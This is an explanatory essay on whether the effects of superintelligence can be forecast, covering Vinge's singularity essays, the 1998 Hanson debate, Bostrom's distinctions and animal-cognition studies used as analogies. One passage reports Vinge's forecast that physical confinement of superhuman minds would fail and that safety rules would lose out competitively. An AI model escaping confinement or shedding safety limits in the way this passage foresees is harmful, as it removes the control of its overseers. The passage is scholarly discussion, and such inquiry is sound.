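# Whether humans can forecast the effects of superintelligence

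## What is meant by saying that superintelligence cannot be forecast?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. People who expect it to appear have argued since the 1980s about whether anyone can know beforehand what it would do to the world.

Some people reason from animals. A dog or a chimpanzee has little hope of understanding what humans want or how they get it. If a superintelligence stood as far above humans as humans stand above dogs, humans would have little hope of understanding it either. Others reason from physics. A superintelligence would be bound by the same physical laws as humans, so its inventions might look familiar even if they were far better than human ones. It would need energy from the sun, the earth or some other source, and every heat engine it built would lose part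 of the heat it took in.

People who make these two arguments often fail to answer each other, because the animal comparison is mainly about minds, while the appeal to physics is mainly about what any mind can do with matter. Defining what a forecast is, and what might be forecast, helps in assessing both arguments.

### Forecasts and their objects

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave an early definition of superintelligence in 1965, when he described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, defines superintelligence as intelligence of far greater than human levels. Neither definition includes a program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else, or a system that does a good engineer's job at a lower price.

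A forecast, as the term is used here, is a statement that some futures are more probable than others. It need not be certain or detailed. A meteorologist who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow has made a forecast without knowing which streets will get wet or at what hour. It is easy to show that nobody could describe a superintelligence's behaviour in detail, but it does not follow that nobody could say anything about it.

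One might also try to predict several different things about a superintelligence. Suppose it sets out to raise a country's electricity supply. One could try to predict its motive for wanting the electricity. One could also try to predict a single action, such as which reactor design it will test on the first morning, or a result, such as whether the supply will go up. Other forecasts could be about limits, such as how much electricity anyone could ever get out of a tonne of fuel, or about timing, such as the year in which all this will happen.

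An answer to one of these questions may not help with the rest. A physicist can work out the energy in a tonne of fuel without knowing why anyone would burn it, and someone who knew the motive perfectly might still have no idea which design would come first. An agent's results can also be easier to predict than its actions. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves exactly could have played as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have foreseen its moves. They nonetheless knew that it would try to win, and they had good reason to expect it to succeed. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do while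 being fairly sure what its actions will achieve.

When superintelligence will arrive is also a separate question from what it will do. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) argues for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, based on estimates of the human brain's processing power and of how soon computers would match it. A person could accept this calculation and have no view on what the machines would do, or could be confident about what a superintelligence would do with a star without knowing whether it will exist in ten years or in a thousand.

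### Where the claim comes from

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, is the writer most responsible for the idea that superintelligence is unforeseeable. He first met the problem when writing stories. In 1966 the magazine *Analog* published his "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee whose intelligence is raised by a computer link. The obvious sequel was a story about the first human to receive the same treatment. Vinge never wrote it, but he tried something similar and sent it to John Campbell, the editor of *Analog*. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else," as Vinge recalls in a passage from his later collection *True Names and Other Dangers* that Arbital reproduces.

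Campbell's point is strong but limited. A story has to specify what its characters think and do, so to show a character solving a problem that no human could solve, a human author would have to supply the solution. A novelist can portray someone who thinks faster than the novelist does by spending a month on a reply that the character gives in a second. But no amount of time will let the novelist write a thought that is entirely beyond them.

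Vinge drew a much larger conclusion. He wrote that he had extrapolated a technology in a straightforward way and found himself over an abyss. When humans create intelligences greater than their own, he argued, history will reach "a kind of singularity", where extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond human understanding. But Campbell's rule about fiction does not obviously extend to history. It covers what a character thinks and does, which falls under single actions on the list above. A forecaster does not have to supply those details. Someone who could never invent the superhuman engineer's reactor might still correctly predict that it will produce electricity.

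The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had already used the word "singularity" in a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann. He recalled a conversation about technical progress so rapid that it seemed to approach an essential singularity, after which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Vinge thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, only faster. Vinge added a mechanism that ordinary progress lacks, which he took from Good. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses humans at all intellectual activities will also design better machines than humans can. Those machines will design better ones, and this "intelligence explosion" will leave human intelligence far behind. Vinge was using the term in public by 1982, at a conference panel at Carnegie Mellon University, and set out the full argument in 1993.

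### The 1993 essay

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, opens by forecasting that people will have the technical means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. Vinge named four routes: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. A friend had teased him that AI enthusiasts always promise results in thirty years, so he gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Good had thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would appear in the twentieth century, but none did, and Vinge's range ends in about four years.

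Vinge treated the date of the singularity as an ordinary empirical question. He based his estimate mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he said what would count against it. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume, which could leave the computers of the day ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. If the minority was right, Vinge expected that hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and that there might never be a singularity.

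The essay makes two arguments that superintelligence cannot be forecast, but does not separate them. One is about speed. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection, which has to test each variant in the real world. Humans can run such tests in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run them faster still would open a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. Developments that people had expected to take a million years might arrive within a century. Existing models of the world would have to be discarded, perhaps almost instantly.

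If all of that is true, a forecast for a given calendar date would become outdated very quickly, because far more would have happened by then. But what happened would not necessarily be unintelligible. Someone with time to read the reports could follow a century's worth of engineering even if it had been done in one year.

Vinge's stronger conclusion depended on the other strand, in which he drew a distinction that later writers have kept using. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind that runs fast. Vinge imagined a prisoner locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought the prisoner, given some years of their own time, could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would get them released. At that ratio, three weeks for the masters would give the prisoner more than 57,000 years to think. Such a mind would be formidable, but it would think the kinds of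 thoughts that humans do.

"Strong superhumanity" is a difference in the kind of mind. To explain it, Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to a single human insight. A million-fold speed-up would fit those years into about nine hours, but nobody expects the dog to reach such an insight by the end. Vinge added that rewiring the dog's mind before speeding it up might give a different result, which suggests that the barrier is how the mind works rather than how fast it runs. If humans stand to a strongly superhuman mind as the dog stands to humans, then more time, more staff or faster computers would not let human forecasters catch up.

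The argument has to establish that humans do stand in that relation, and the essay does not establish it. Vinge acknowledged as much when he said that he had only analogies for what happens a month or two after the event, and the analogy he offered was the rise of humankind. His other evidence was the experience of his fellow science fiction writers. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to stay within known science, had once set their most extravagant inventions millions of years ahead, but now they found "an opaque wall across the future" not far ahead. This is a real observation about writing fiction, but it has Campbell's limitation, because it concerns the writers' inability to write specific stories.

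Vinge's essay also contains many predictions about life after the singularity. He expected that physical confinement of the new minds would fail, and that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine weaker than its unrestricted rivals, so human competition would favour the more dangerous versions. Machines of only human ability would still be useful as components in larger systems. Strongly superhuman entities would probably exchange thoughts much faster than speech or writing allows, and parts of one self might be copied into another or merged with it. From this Vinge inferred that the new era would not fit the usual frame of good and evil, since that frame assumes separate, unchanging minds joined by narrow channels. Whether or not this inference is right, it is a forecast, because it derives a consequence for the world from a supposed feature of the technology. Vinge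 even wrote that thinking about strong superhumanity would yield the best guesses about the world after the singularity, which makes sense only if some guesses are better than others.

Vinge's public statements were blunter. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Anderson logged in a database of early predictions about the internet, he said he called the event a singularity because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". This wording spread, and critics attacked it.

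### The 1998 discussion

The most careful examination of the claim came from a debate that the economist Robin Hanson set up in 1998. He thought conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to test it. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) says he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, including the physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, and Good. Thirteen sent comments. Vinge answered them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join in on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted eight of the commentaries in an anthology fifteen years later.

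The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote a well-known book on superintelligence, pointed out that people used "the singularity" to mean at least three different things, and he named each one. "Verticality" is the claim that technological progress becomes extremely fast. "Superintelligence" is the claim that intelligence greater than human comes into being. "Unpredictability" is the claim that people cannot know what comes afterwards. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but it was unclear whether all three were part of the definition. If progress became extremely fast and superhuman minds appeared, but people had foreseen much of what followed, it was unclear whether there had been no singularity or whether Vinge had been wrong about its nature.

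Separating the claims matters because evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another, although Bostrom called this a purely verbal question. Good's argument about machines designing better machines supports Superintelligence, and perhaps Verticality, but has no direct bearing on Unpredictability. The claims also don't have to come true together. Vinge agreed with Bostrom that very powerful manufacturing technology without superhuman minds would not produce a singularity, since the design problems would grow until progress levelled off. He also allowed for a "soft take-off", in which superhuman intelligence arrives slowly.

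Bostrom doubted Unpredictability even if the other two claims held. He noted that it is a very strong claim, because it says that knowledge of the world after superintelligence is impossible, not just that people currently have little of it. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make things go well, because they could not tell which present actions would help. He thought some things could be predicted with reasonable confidence, for instance that the resulting civilisation would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also distinguished predicting a world from imagining life in it. People might know that future minds would enjoy extraordinary pleasures without knowing what those pleasures feel like. The minds would be incomprehensible in that sense, but people could still predict much of their behaviour.

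Bostrom (1997) had raised a different objection a year earlier. If the singularity is defined as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, then whether it occurs depends on the observer. It would not occur for someone who could make even one meaningful prediction, however violently the world was changing. Moravec had told Vinge something similar at the 1982 conference. According to the interview in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Moravec agreed with the substance but disliked the word, because a person who took part in the change and grew more intelligent along the way would find it smooth and clear. Vinge granted that his own point might then be moot. The question of forecasting still makes sense if it specifies the forecaster, which here means unaided humans judging before the event.

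Another participant in these exchanges pointed out in a July 1998 post that "unpredictable" is ambiguous. People in 1798 could not have predicted 1898, he wrote, and people in 1898 could not have predicted 1998, yet Benjamin Franklin had already imagined something like cryonics, the preservation of the dead for later revival. On this reading, the horizon that worried Vinge was different because people would be unable even to imagine the possibilities, let alone choose between them. The difference matters to anyone who assigns probabilities, because a forecaster who can list the possible outcomes but not rank them can still prepare for several, while one whose list omits the actual outcome may prepare for everything on it and still be unprepared.

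### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

Vinge noticed that people who had once mostly doubted that machines could reach human level now mostly criticized his conjecture that superhumans would be unknowable. He responded with what he called the mild form of his claim, which he said he still found very credible. It holds that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

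Vinge also said in his replies that nothing would become infinite. He had borrowed the word "singularity" from physics and mathematics, where it marks the point at which a simple model stops working and people need a more complicated one. Read literally, this is a modest claim, since it allows that a more complicated description exists. Even Vinge treated some limits on superintelligence as knowable. He did not expect superhumans to discover first causes or compute with infinite numbers, and he accepted the physicist Michael Nielsen's point that some clearly stated goals are unattainable for anyone.

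Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in general terms, though perhaps slowly. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found what he called a level-headed view increasingly plausible. Most of what goes on in a human mind is not conscious, and the self-aware part may be quite small. On that view, he suggested, a superhuman might have a far larger and more complicated unconscious that coordinated vast amounts of information, with a decision-maker at the top not much deeper than a person. To an observer it would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition. If that picture is right, people might understand what such a mind was deciding about but be unable to follow how it reached the decision.

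The critics also complained that the word "unknowable" stopped other people from inquiring further. Anders Sandberg, another commentator, compared it to the phrase "It is the Will of God", and Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it in this way. Vinge did not quite do so, but he said that he liked to speculate about superhumans and that if the take-off were soft, it would be "a matter of life and death" for people to do so. Within two weeks he had ranked the possibilities for the mailing list. He thought a very fast take-off in finely distributed computer systems was most likely. Second was no singularity at all, because engineers never learn to manage complex software, and two gentler routes tied for third. He made fun of himself for betting, but ranking futures by probability is forecasting in the sense defined above.

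He also offered signs to watch for. If builders of very powerful systems gave up deterministic engineering for methods more like biology, he wrote, the singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in biological terms. This was a good forecast, since the neural networks that took over AI research in the 2010s get their abilities from training, and their makers cannot tell from the design how they will behave. But it concerned the approach to superintelligence, so it does not help settle the dispute about what can be forecast after superintelligence arrives.

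Hanson was mostly satisfied. In *Singularity* (1998), a message to the list on 7 September, he wrote that Vinge apparently did not mean "unknowable" literally, and that it was hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable". He still disagreed with Vinge about timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that it is very hard to picture what humanity's descendants might become after another billion years of improving their technology. Vinge was saying that a change this large could come within a few years of the first superhuman machines, which he expected within decades. Hanson thought the support for this was thin. It seemed to rest on the idea that progress speeds up when the processors involved do. But progress had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster over the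 last century without much increase in the rate of progress.

Nearly everyone accepts knowing very little about the very distant future, and it doesn't trouble them because no decision today depends on it. If Vinge was right about the pace of change, a future just as hard to predict would begin within the lifetimes of people now making plans.

Vinge's later statements go beyond the mild form. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, notes for a talk in a series on long-term thinking, Vinge (2007) says that events after the singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". He adds that, almost by definition, this makes long-term thinking impractical in any future that contains a singularity, so he devoted the talk to futures without one. He still forecast that settlements in space would probably be important after a singularity too, though embedded in "inconceivabilities".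 In the interview that Orban recorded the following year, Vinge sided more firmly than most people with those who think that nobody can see past the singularity, and said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

How much these comparisons prove depends on which animal one picks and what that animal can anticipate. Vinge used a dog in 1993, a flatworm in 2007 and a goldfish in 2008 as though they were interchangeable, but a dog often knows when its owner is about to go for a walk, while a flatworm has no notion of a human being. Hal Finney, who took part in the 1998 exchange, argued that even insects act on a rough model of humans that is good enough for their purposes.

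### The strong claim and the moderate claim

Vinge held two positions at different times, which makes them easy to confuse. The strong claim is that humans can know nothing useful in advance about a world with superintelligence. The 1995 interview and the flatworm analogy are examples of this claim. The moderate claim is that such a world would be much harder to understand in advance than past changes were, but not wholly unknowable. Vinge defended the moderate claim against his critics in 1998.

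The claims need different evidence. The strong claim is universal, so a single useful and well-founded forecast would refute it. The prediction that energy will still be conserved after superintelligence arrives is almost certainly true, but a defender of the strong claim can dismiss it unless it helps somebody choose between courses of action. The strong claim is also hard to reconcile with the reasons people give for it. "The human era will be ended" is a statement about the world after superintelligence, and someone who offers it as a reason for concern cannot also hold that nothing useful can be said about that world.

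The moderate claim is comparative, so no single successful forecast could overturn it. Rejecting it would require showing that the effects of superintelligence are about as foreseeable as those of the steam engine or the computer were beforehand. People foresaw those poorly, so even this would not show that humans can forecast superintelligence well. The claim can also be much truer of some kinds of prediction than of others. A person could reasonably hold that humans can predict almost none of a superintelligence's individual actions, can partly predict the results, and already know some of its limits from physics.

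## How much do animals understand about humans?

The animal comparison depends on the assumption that animals cannot predict humans, which Vinge treated as obvious when he used the dog, the flatworm and the goldfish as examples. Finney (1998) thought the assumption needed checking even in the most extreme version of the comparison, where posthumans are to humans as humans are to insects. In a July 1998 post, he pointed out that insects probably do not understand anything, in the usual sense of the word. Their failure to understand humans is therefore weak evidence about creatures that do understand things.

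To make the comparison fair, Finney considered insects' models of the world instead of their understanding. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to, so its behaviour embodies a model of the world even if it acts entirely on instinct. Finney asked whether that model predicts humans in its own terms, and concluded that it often does. In the butterfly's model, a human is a possible threat, and some people who approach butterflies do want to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have long thrived around people without any idea of what people are doing. Finney thought humans might likewise reach some simple and correct conclusions about posthumans, even if the posthumans' mental lives were far beyond them.

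Insects pass this test partly because it is so easy. A butterfly flees cows as well as collectors, so its flight is hardly a prediction about humans in particular. Natural selection also built the butterfly's model over a vast number of generations, as butterflies with worse models died. Humans would have no such history with a superintelligence. Apes and dogs are closer to the human case because they can learn about particular people within a lifetime. Psychologists have spent decades measuring what these animals expect people to do.

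### Telling "won't" from "can't"

In 1997 the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call reviewed what primates know about others. Tomasello (2022) recalls in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* that at the time nobody doubted apes could predict behaviour from visible cues and past experience. The dispute was about whether apes understood anything behind the behaviour, such as a goal, and Tomasello and Call found no solid evidence that they did. In one experiment, chimpanzees had shown no preference for a person who spilled their juice by accident over one who poured it on the floor deliberately.

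Call, Hare and colleagues (2004), in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, got a different result with a simpler method. A person passed food to a chimpanzee through a hole in a clear panel, but on some trials the food didn't get through. Sometimes the person was unwilling to give it, and teased the chimpanzee by offering the food and pulling it back. At other times the person was unable to, and fumbled and dropped the food or tried to push it through a hole that was too small. The chimpanzee got nothing either way, but it left earlier and begged or protested more when the person was unwilling.

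The chimpanzee study tested only twelve animals, and Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023) note in *Unwilling or unable?* that neither of its measures distinguished teasing from both kinds of failure. The chimpanzees left sooner when the person teased them than when the person was clumsy, but not sooner than when something blocked the food. Their begging differed between teasing and blocked food, but not between teasing and clumsiness. Capuchin monkeys, Tonkean macaques, horses and African grey parrots have also reacted differently to unwilling and unable people, in samples of three to 21 animals.

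Studies of dogs have been larger. *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* (Schünemann, Keller and colleagues, 2021) tested 51 dogs that could walk round a transparent partition to reach food. The dogs waited longest when the experimenter withheld the food on purpose. On average, 43% of a dog's total waiting time was in that condition, compared with 32% when she dropped the food and 25% when something blocked the gap in the partition. But she also said "ha-ha!" when teasing and "oops!" when fumbling, so the dogs may have been responding to her voice. Völter and colleagues removed the exclamations, closed off the route to the food and tested 96 dogs in two experiments. Even so, the dogs were more impatient when the person was teasing them.

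Völter and colleagues then tested whether the dogs preferred one experimenter over the other, and found no measurable preference. The dogs could tell a grudging act from a clumsy one, but there was no sign that they used the difference to predict which person would be more generous later.

### Where a mistaken person will look

Predicting someone who is wrong about the facts is harder, because the prediction has to follow what that person believes. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans short films while an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. In one film, a man watches someone in a King Kong suit hide in one of two haystacks. In another, he watches King Kong hide a stolen stone in one of two boxes. While the man is away, King Kong leaves or the stone is removed.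 The man then returns and heads for a point midway between the two hiding places. An ape that expects him to act on his outdated belief should look at the place where he thinks King Kong or the stone is still hidden.

Of 40 apes that saw the haystack film, 30 looked at one of the two haystacks as the man approached, and 20 of those 30 looked first at the correct one. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. The result was stronger with the second film, where 22 of 30 apes looked at a box and 17 of those 22 chose the correct one. No ape had seen this man search while he was mistaken, and the scenes were too odd for the apes to have seen anything similar before.

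Krupenye and colleagues conceded that a simple rule could produce the same looks. An ape might have learned that people search for things where they last saw them, and could apply that rule without any notion of belief. Researchers call such an animal a behaviour reader, as opposed to a mind reader.

Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, tested whether apes use their own experience to work out what a person can see. They showed 47 apes one of two barriers that looked identical from a distance. One was opaque, and the other was a mesh that was see-through from close up. All the apes then watched the same film, in which a man hid behind such a barrier while someone dressed as King Kong removed an object that had been hidden in one of two boxes. Only an ape that used its own experience of the barrier could know whether the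 man had seen this happen. Apes that knew the barrier as opaque looked longer at the box where the man had last seen the object, while apes that knew it as see-through showed no such bias. However, the groups did not differ in which box they looked at first, and the result is based on the 30 apes that looked at either box. Most of the 47 had also taken part in an earlier study.

The original method comes from a 2007 experiment on two-year-old children, and later studies have failed to reproduce its results. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed twice, with 48 and then 78 children. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 toddlers, with two of the original experimenters on the team, and found no evidence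 that the children anticipated the action. Kano and colleagues had answered the earlier failures by pointing out that their apes succeeded on the version of the task that had been hardest to reproduce in humans. They suggested that dramatic films may hold an audience's attention better. That is possible, but the method needs more independent testing, because it has worked with apes but failed in these later studies of children.

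Evidence from what apes do, rather than where they look, is divided. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) reports that apes as a group behaved differently towards a person depending on whether the person's belief was true or false. Tomasello, who co-wrote both that paper and the 2016 one, nevertheless argued in 2022 that apes keep track of what others have perceived without understanding that a belief can be wrong.

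### Bonobos and an ignorant partner

The most recent dispute is about whether apes know when a person does not know something. *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) reports an experiment with three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco. A bonobo watched an experimenter hide food under one of three cups. A second experimenter, the bonobo's partner, sat behind a barrier that either blocked his view or let him watch through a window. The partner then waited ten seconds, wondering aloud where the food was, before choosing a cup. If he found the food, the bonobo ate it.

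Each bonobo had 24 trials with an ignorant partner and 24 with a knowledgeable one. The odds that a bonobo would point were about three and a half times as high when the partner was ignorant, and the bonobos pointed sooner. The primatologist Catherine Crockford, who was not involved, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three animals showed the effect, but that she would have liked more subjects.

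Two published replies questioned what the bonobos had understood. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, noted that the trials with a knowledgeable partner looked almost the same as the warm-up trials, in which food had always arrived without any pointing. The bonobos might have learned that they didn't need to point. With an ignorant partner who had to guess among three cups, staying still brought food only a third of the time.

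Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, objected that the bonobos may have had no expectation about what their partner knew or would do. They compared this to being chained in a dungeon with the key lying outside the window as a stranger walks past. You would bang on the window and point at the key, even with no idea what the stranger knew or would do next. To show that bonobos represent ignorance, an experiment would have to show them making a definite prediction, such as that an ignorant person will look for information, or being surprised when such a person finds the food at once among fifty hiding places. In their *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye preferred their own interpretation but agreed that their experiment could not rule this one out.

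This objection also applies to Finney's insects. An agent that cannot predict another may still find an action that works whatever the other does, such as fleeing from everything large or pointing at the food. An animal's success in living alongside humans is therefore weaker evidence that it can predict them than Finney thought.

### Behaviour readers in unfamiliar situations

For everyday purposes, it matters little whether an animal reads minds or behaviour. A dog that has learned that its owner reaches for the lead before a walk will predict walks as accurately as a dog that understands its owner's plans. Emery and Clayton (2016) complained in *An avian perspective on simulating other minds* that four decades of research on animals' theory of mind had generated more confusion than clarity, but a forecaster can ignore much of the dispute over whether animals read minds.

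The two kinds of animal behave differently in new situations, because rules about behaviour cover only situations that resemble earlier ones, while an idea of what someone wants or has seen can be applied to a new case. This is why the barrier experiment with apes matters, and dogs have failed a version of it. Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, put a transparent screen inside one tunnel and an opaque screen inside another, and let dogs find out which was which. The dogs remembered the difference, and when the experimenter sat out of sight and made chopping noises with a knife, 23 of 32 went first to the tunnel they could see through. But they did not follow her gaze any more readily when she looked through the transparent screen than when she looked at the opaque one. In a second task, where dogs could steal a forbidden treat,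 they did not favour the spot that she could not see. The study tested 92 dogs in all.

The same animals are skilled at reading people when the cues are visible. Dogs respond to whether a person's eyes are open, whether the person is facing them and whether the room is lit. Even their best-known skill, following a pointing finger, seems to depend heavily on exactly what the person does. *ManyDogs 1* (ManyDogs Project, Espinosa and colleagues, 2023) tested 455 dogs at 20 research sites with food under one of two cups. In one condition, the experimenter made eye contact, said the dog's name and then pointed. In the other, she looked away, cleared her throat and pointed. The dogs did slightly better than chance in both conditions, with no difference between the two, and followed the pointing less often than earlier studies had reported. The team had said beforehand that such a result could mean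 dogs have learned to link the gesture with a reward and do not take it as a message.

### Recognizing dangerous people

Wild animals have more at stake in predicting humans, and some of them make fine distinctions between people. Elephants in Kenya's Amboseli National Park often come into conflict with Maasai herders, and less often with Kamba farmers. *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) recognise human visual attention* (2025) summarizes experiments there. The elephants reacted more fearfully to clothes that a Maasai person had worn than to those a Kamba person had worn, and more aggressively to red cloth of the kind Maasai wear than to white cloth. They also became more defensive when researchers played recordings of Maasai men than when they played recordings of Kamba men, Maasai women or Maasai boys.

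Crows learn individual human faces. At the University of Washington, John Marzluff and colleagues wore a caveman mask while they trapped crows. For years afterwards, crows on the campus, including some that had never been trapped, scolded people who wore the mask.

These are useful predictions about a much more intelligent species, and they concern danger, which the weaker party most needs to know about. But both dangers come from recognizable people, happen repeatedly, and leave survivors. An elephant that escapes a spear can avoid the next man who sounds like the one who threw it, and its relatives can learn from its alarm.

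Humans sometimes remove the animals that others would have learned from. *Effects of social disruption in elephants persist decades after culling* compares the Amboseli elephants with a population at Pilanesberg in South Africa, which wildlife managers founded with young orphans from culls elsewhere. When researchers played the calls of unfamiliar elephants, the Amboseli herds bunched together most defensively at the calls of older and more dominant animals. The Pilanesberg herds did not make this distinction, even decades after the culls, apparently because the orphans had grown up without elders to teach them. An elephant could not have predicted a cull from its ordinary dealings with people, or known that the people who ordered it were managing the size of a population.

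### What animals do not foresee

In each of the experiments with apes and dogs, the human wants something the animal could also want, such as food, a lost object or revenge on an enemy, and gets it or fails to get it within a minute or so. Researchers chose these scenes because apes and dogs might be able to follow them. Much of what humans do to animals serves goals the animals could not share and takes longer to play out.

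A hen does not know that people bred her and her ancestors to lay more eggs. A dog can learn that a trip to the vet ends with a needle, but it cannot understand that the injection prevents a disease. Since the late 1970s, European governments have scattered baits containing rabies vaccine and have cleared the disease from foxes across most of western Europe. A fox that finds one of these baits correctly predicts that it is good to eat, but does not know that people left it there to vaccinate foxes.

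Habitat loss is perhaps the most instructive case, because people can cause it without intending to harm the animal. Orangutans in Borneo have lost much of their forest to palm oil plantations. An orangutan might well anticipate where a man will look for a stone he has lost, like those shown the King Kong films. It might also learn to keep away from men with chainsaws. But the size of the forest in twenty years depends on the price of cooking oil and on who owns the land, and an orangutan cannot represent either. Similarly, a butterfly that models humans only as threats or non-threats cannot represent someone who means it no harm but drains the meadow where it lives.

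### The pig's forecast

In 1912, Bertrand Russell used a chicken to illustrate the weakness of reasoning from past regularities. The chicken expects food from the man who has fed it every day of its life, but one day he wrings its neck instead. The example also shows that a forecaster can be right almost every time and still miss the event that matters most to it.

Suppose a pig arrives at a fattening farm and gets food every morning for 150 days. It starts with no opinion about how reliable the food is and learns by Laplace's rule of succession, under which something that has happened on all of the past *n* days has a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of happening on the next. After ten days, the pig gives breakfast a probability of 11/12, or about 92%. After 150 days, it gives 151/152, or more than 99%. The pig is most confident on the morning the lorry comes to take it to slaughter, when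 its forecast is wrong for the first time after 150 correct ones.

More mornings of the same kind would not have helped the pig work out why the farmer fed it. He might feed pigs because he is fond of them or because he wants to sell the meat. By Bayes's rule, each observation multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of the observation's probability under one to its probability under the other. Both explanations make each day's breakfast practically certain, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. A pig that started out thinking the two explanations equally likely would still think so after 150 days, however sure it had become that breakfast would come.

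The pig could have foreseen its death if it had known why farmers keep pigs. It could also have done so without knowing why, if it had a record of earlier pigs. Suppose every earlier batch had left by lorry at about six months old and none had ever come back. The pig could then have predicted the right week from that pattern, without understanding meat or money. But the pigs who could supply this record are dead, so each new batch starts without one. A human visitor to the farm can easily predict the slaughter, so it is unpredictable only from the pigs' position.

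Humans who try to forecast a superintelligence also have no record to learn from, since nobody has seen an earlier civilisation build one. If their relationship to it were like that of pigs or apes to humans, they could still expect to predict a good deal about it. They would learn how it behaved in recurring situations, and could often tell what it wanted when they wanted the same thing. That contradicts the strong claim, because an elephant that avoids dangerous people knows something useful about humans. But the acts that settled the humans' future might well be unprecedented and done for purposes they did not share, and they would get no warning of those acts from a long run of correct everyday predictions.

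Routine predictions are still useful to animals. A rat that knows when a household goes to sleep eats better on most nights of its life. Foresight would not always save the weaker party, since a pig that knew the date of its slaughter would still be in the pen. Humans, however, are asking about a superintelligence before anyone has built one, so a correct forecast of even one decisive act could change what they do.

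## Is human understanding limited in the way an animal's is?

Elephants, dogs and apes can predict some human behavior, but they miss much of what matters most to the animals themselves. This comparison applies to humans only if the gap between humans and a superintelligence would be roughly like the gap between animals and humans. Several writers deny that such a gap is possible. They argue that animals fail to understand people because they lack a general ability that humans have, and that a mind with this ability can understand any other mind, at least in outline.

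In 1998, Hanson argued against Vinge that the goldfish comparison treats intelligence as a single ladder on which no creature can understand anything much higher up. He thought one mind's grasp of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and on how much it knows about minds. A goldfish seems unable to think abstractly, but humans can, and they can also draw on computer science, neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour. Hanson allowed that the best account of superhuman minds might need concepts that nobody had yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that humans could not develop them or learn them from someone else. People had learned a great deal about quantum computers, for example, after only a few years of serious work. He added that groups already understand things that no single member does, so humanity can handle more complexity than any one person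 can.

### A step that happens only once

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding expands Hanson's point into a claim about history. He argues that humans have two abilities that chimpanzees lack entirely. The first is symbolic language, which has allowed humans to build sciences that predict the motion of the planets and explain the history of life, while chimpanzees have no science. The second is improving on their ancestors' inventions. Some other animals use or even shape tools, but none accumulates technology. A more intelligent machine could refine human theories and harvest more energy, but it could not be the first to discover evolution, because humans already have.

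Vinding stresses that neither step followed automatically from a bigger brain. The earliest humans could presumably have learned modern mathematics, but they had no culture to teach it. If culture produced much of the gap between chimpanzees and modern people, a better "brain" in one machine would not necessarily create a similar gap by itself.

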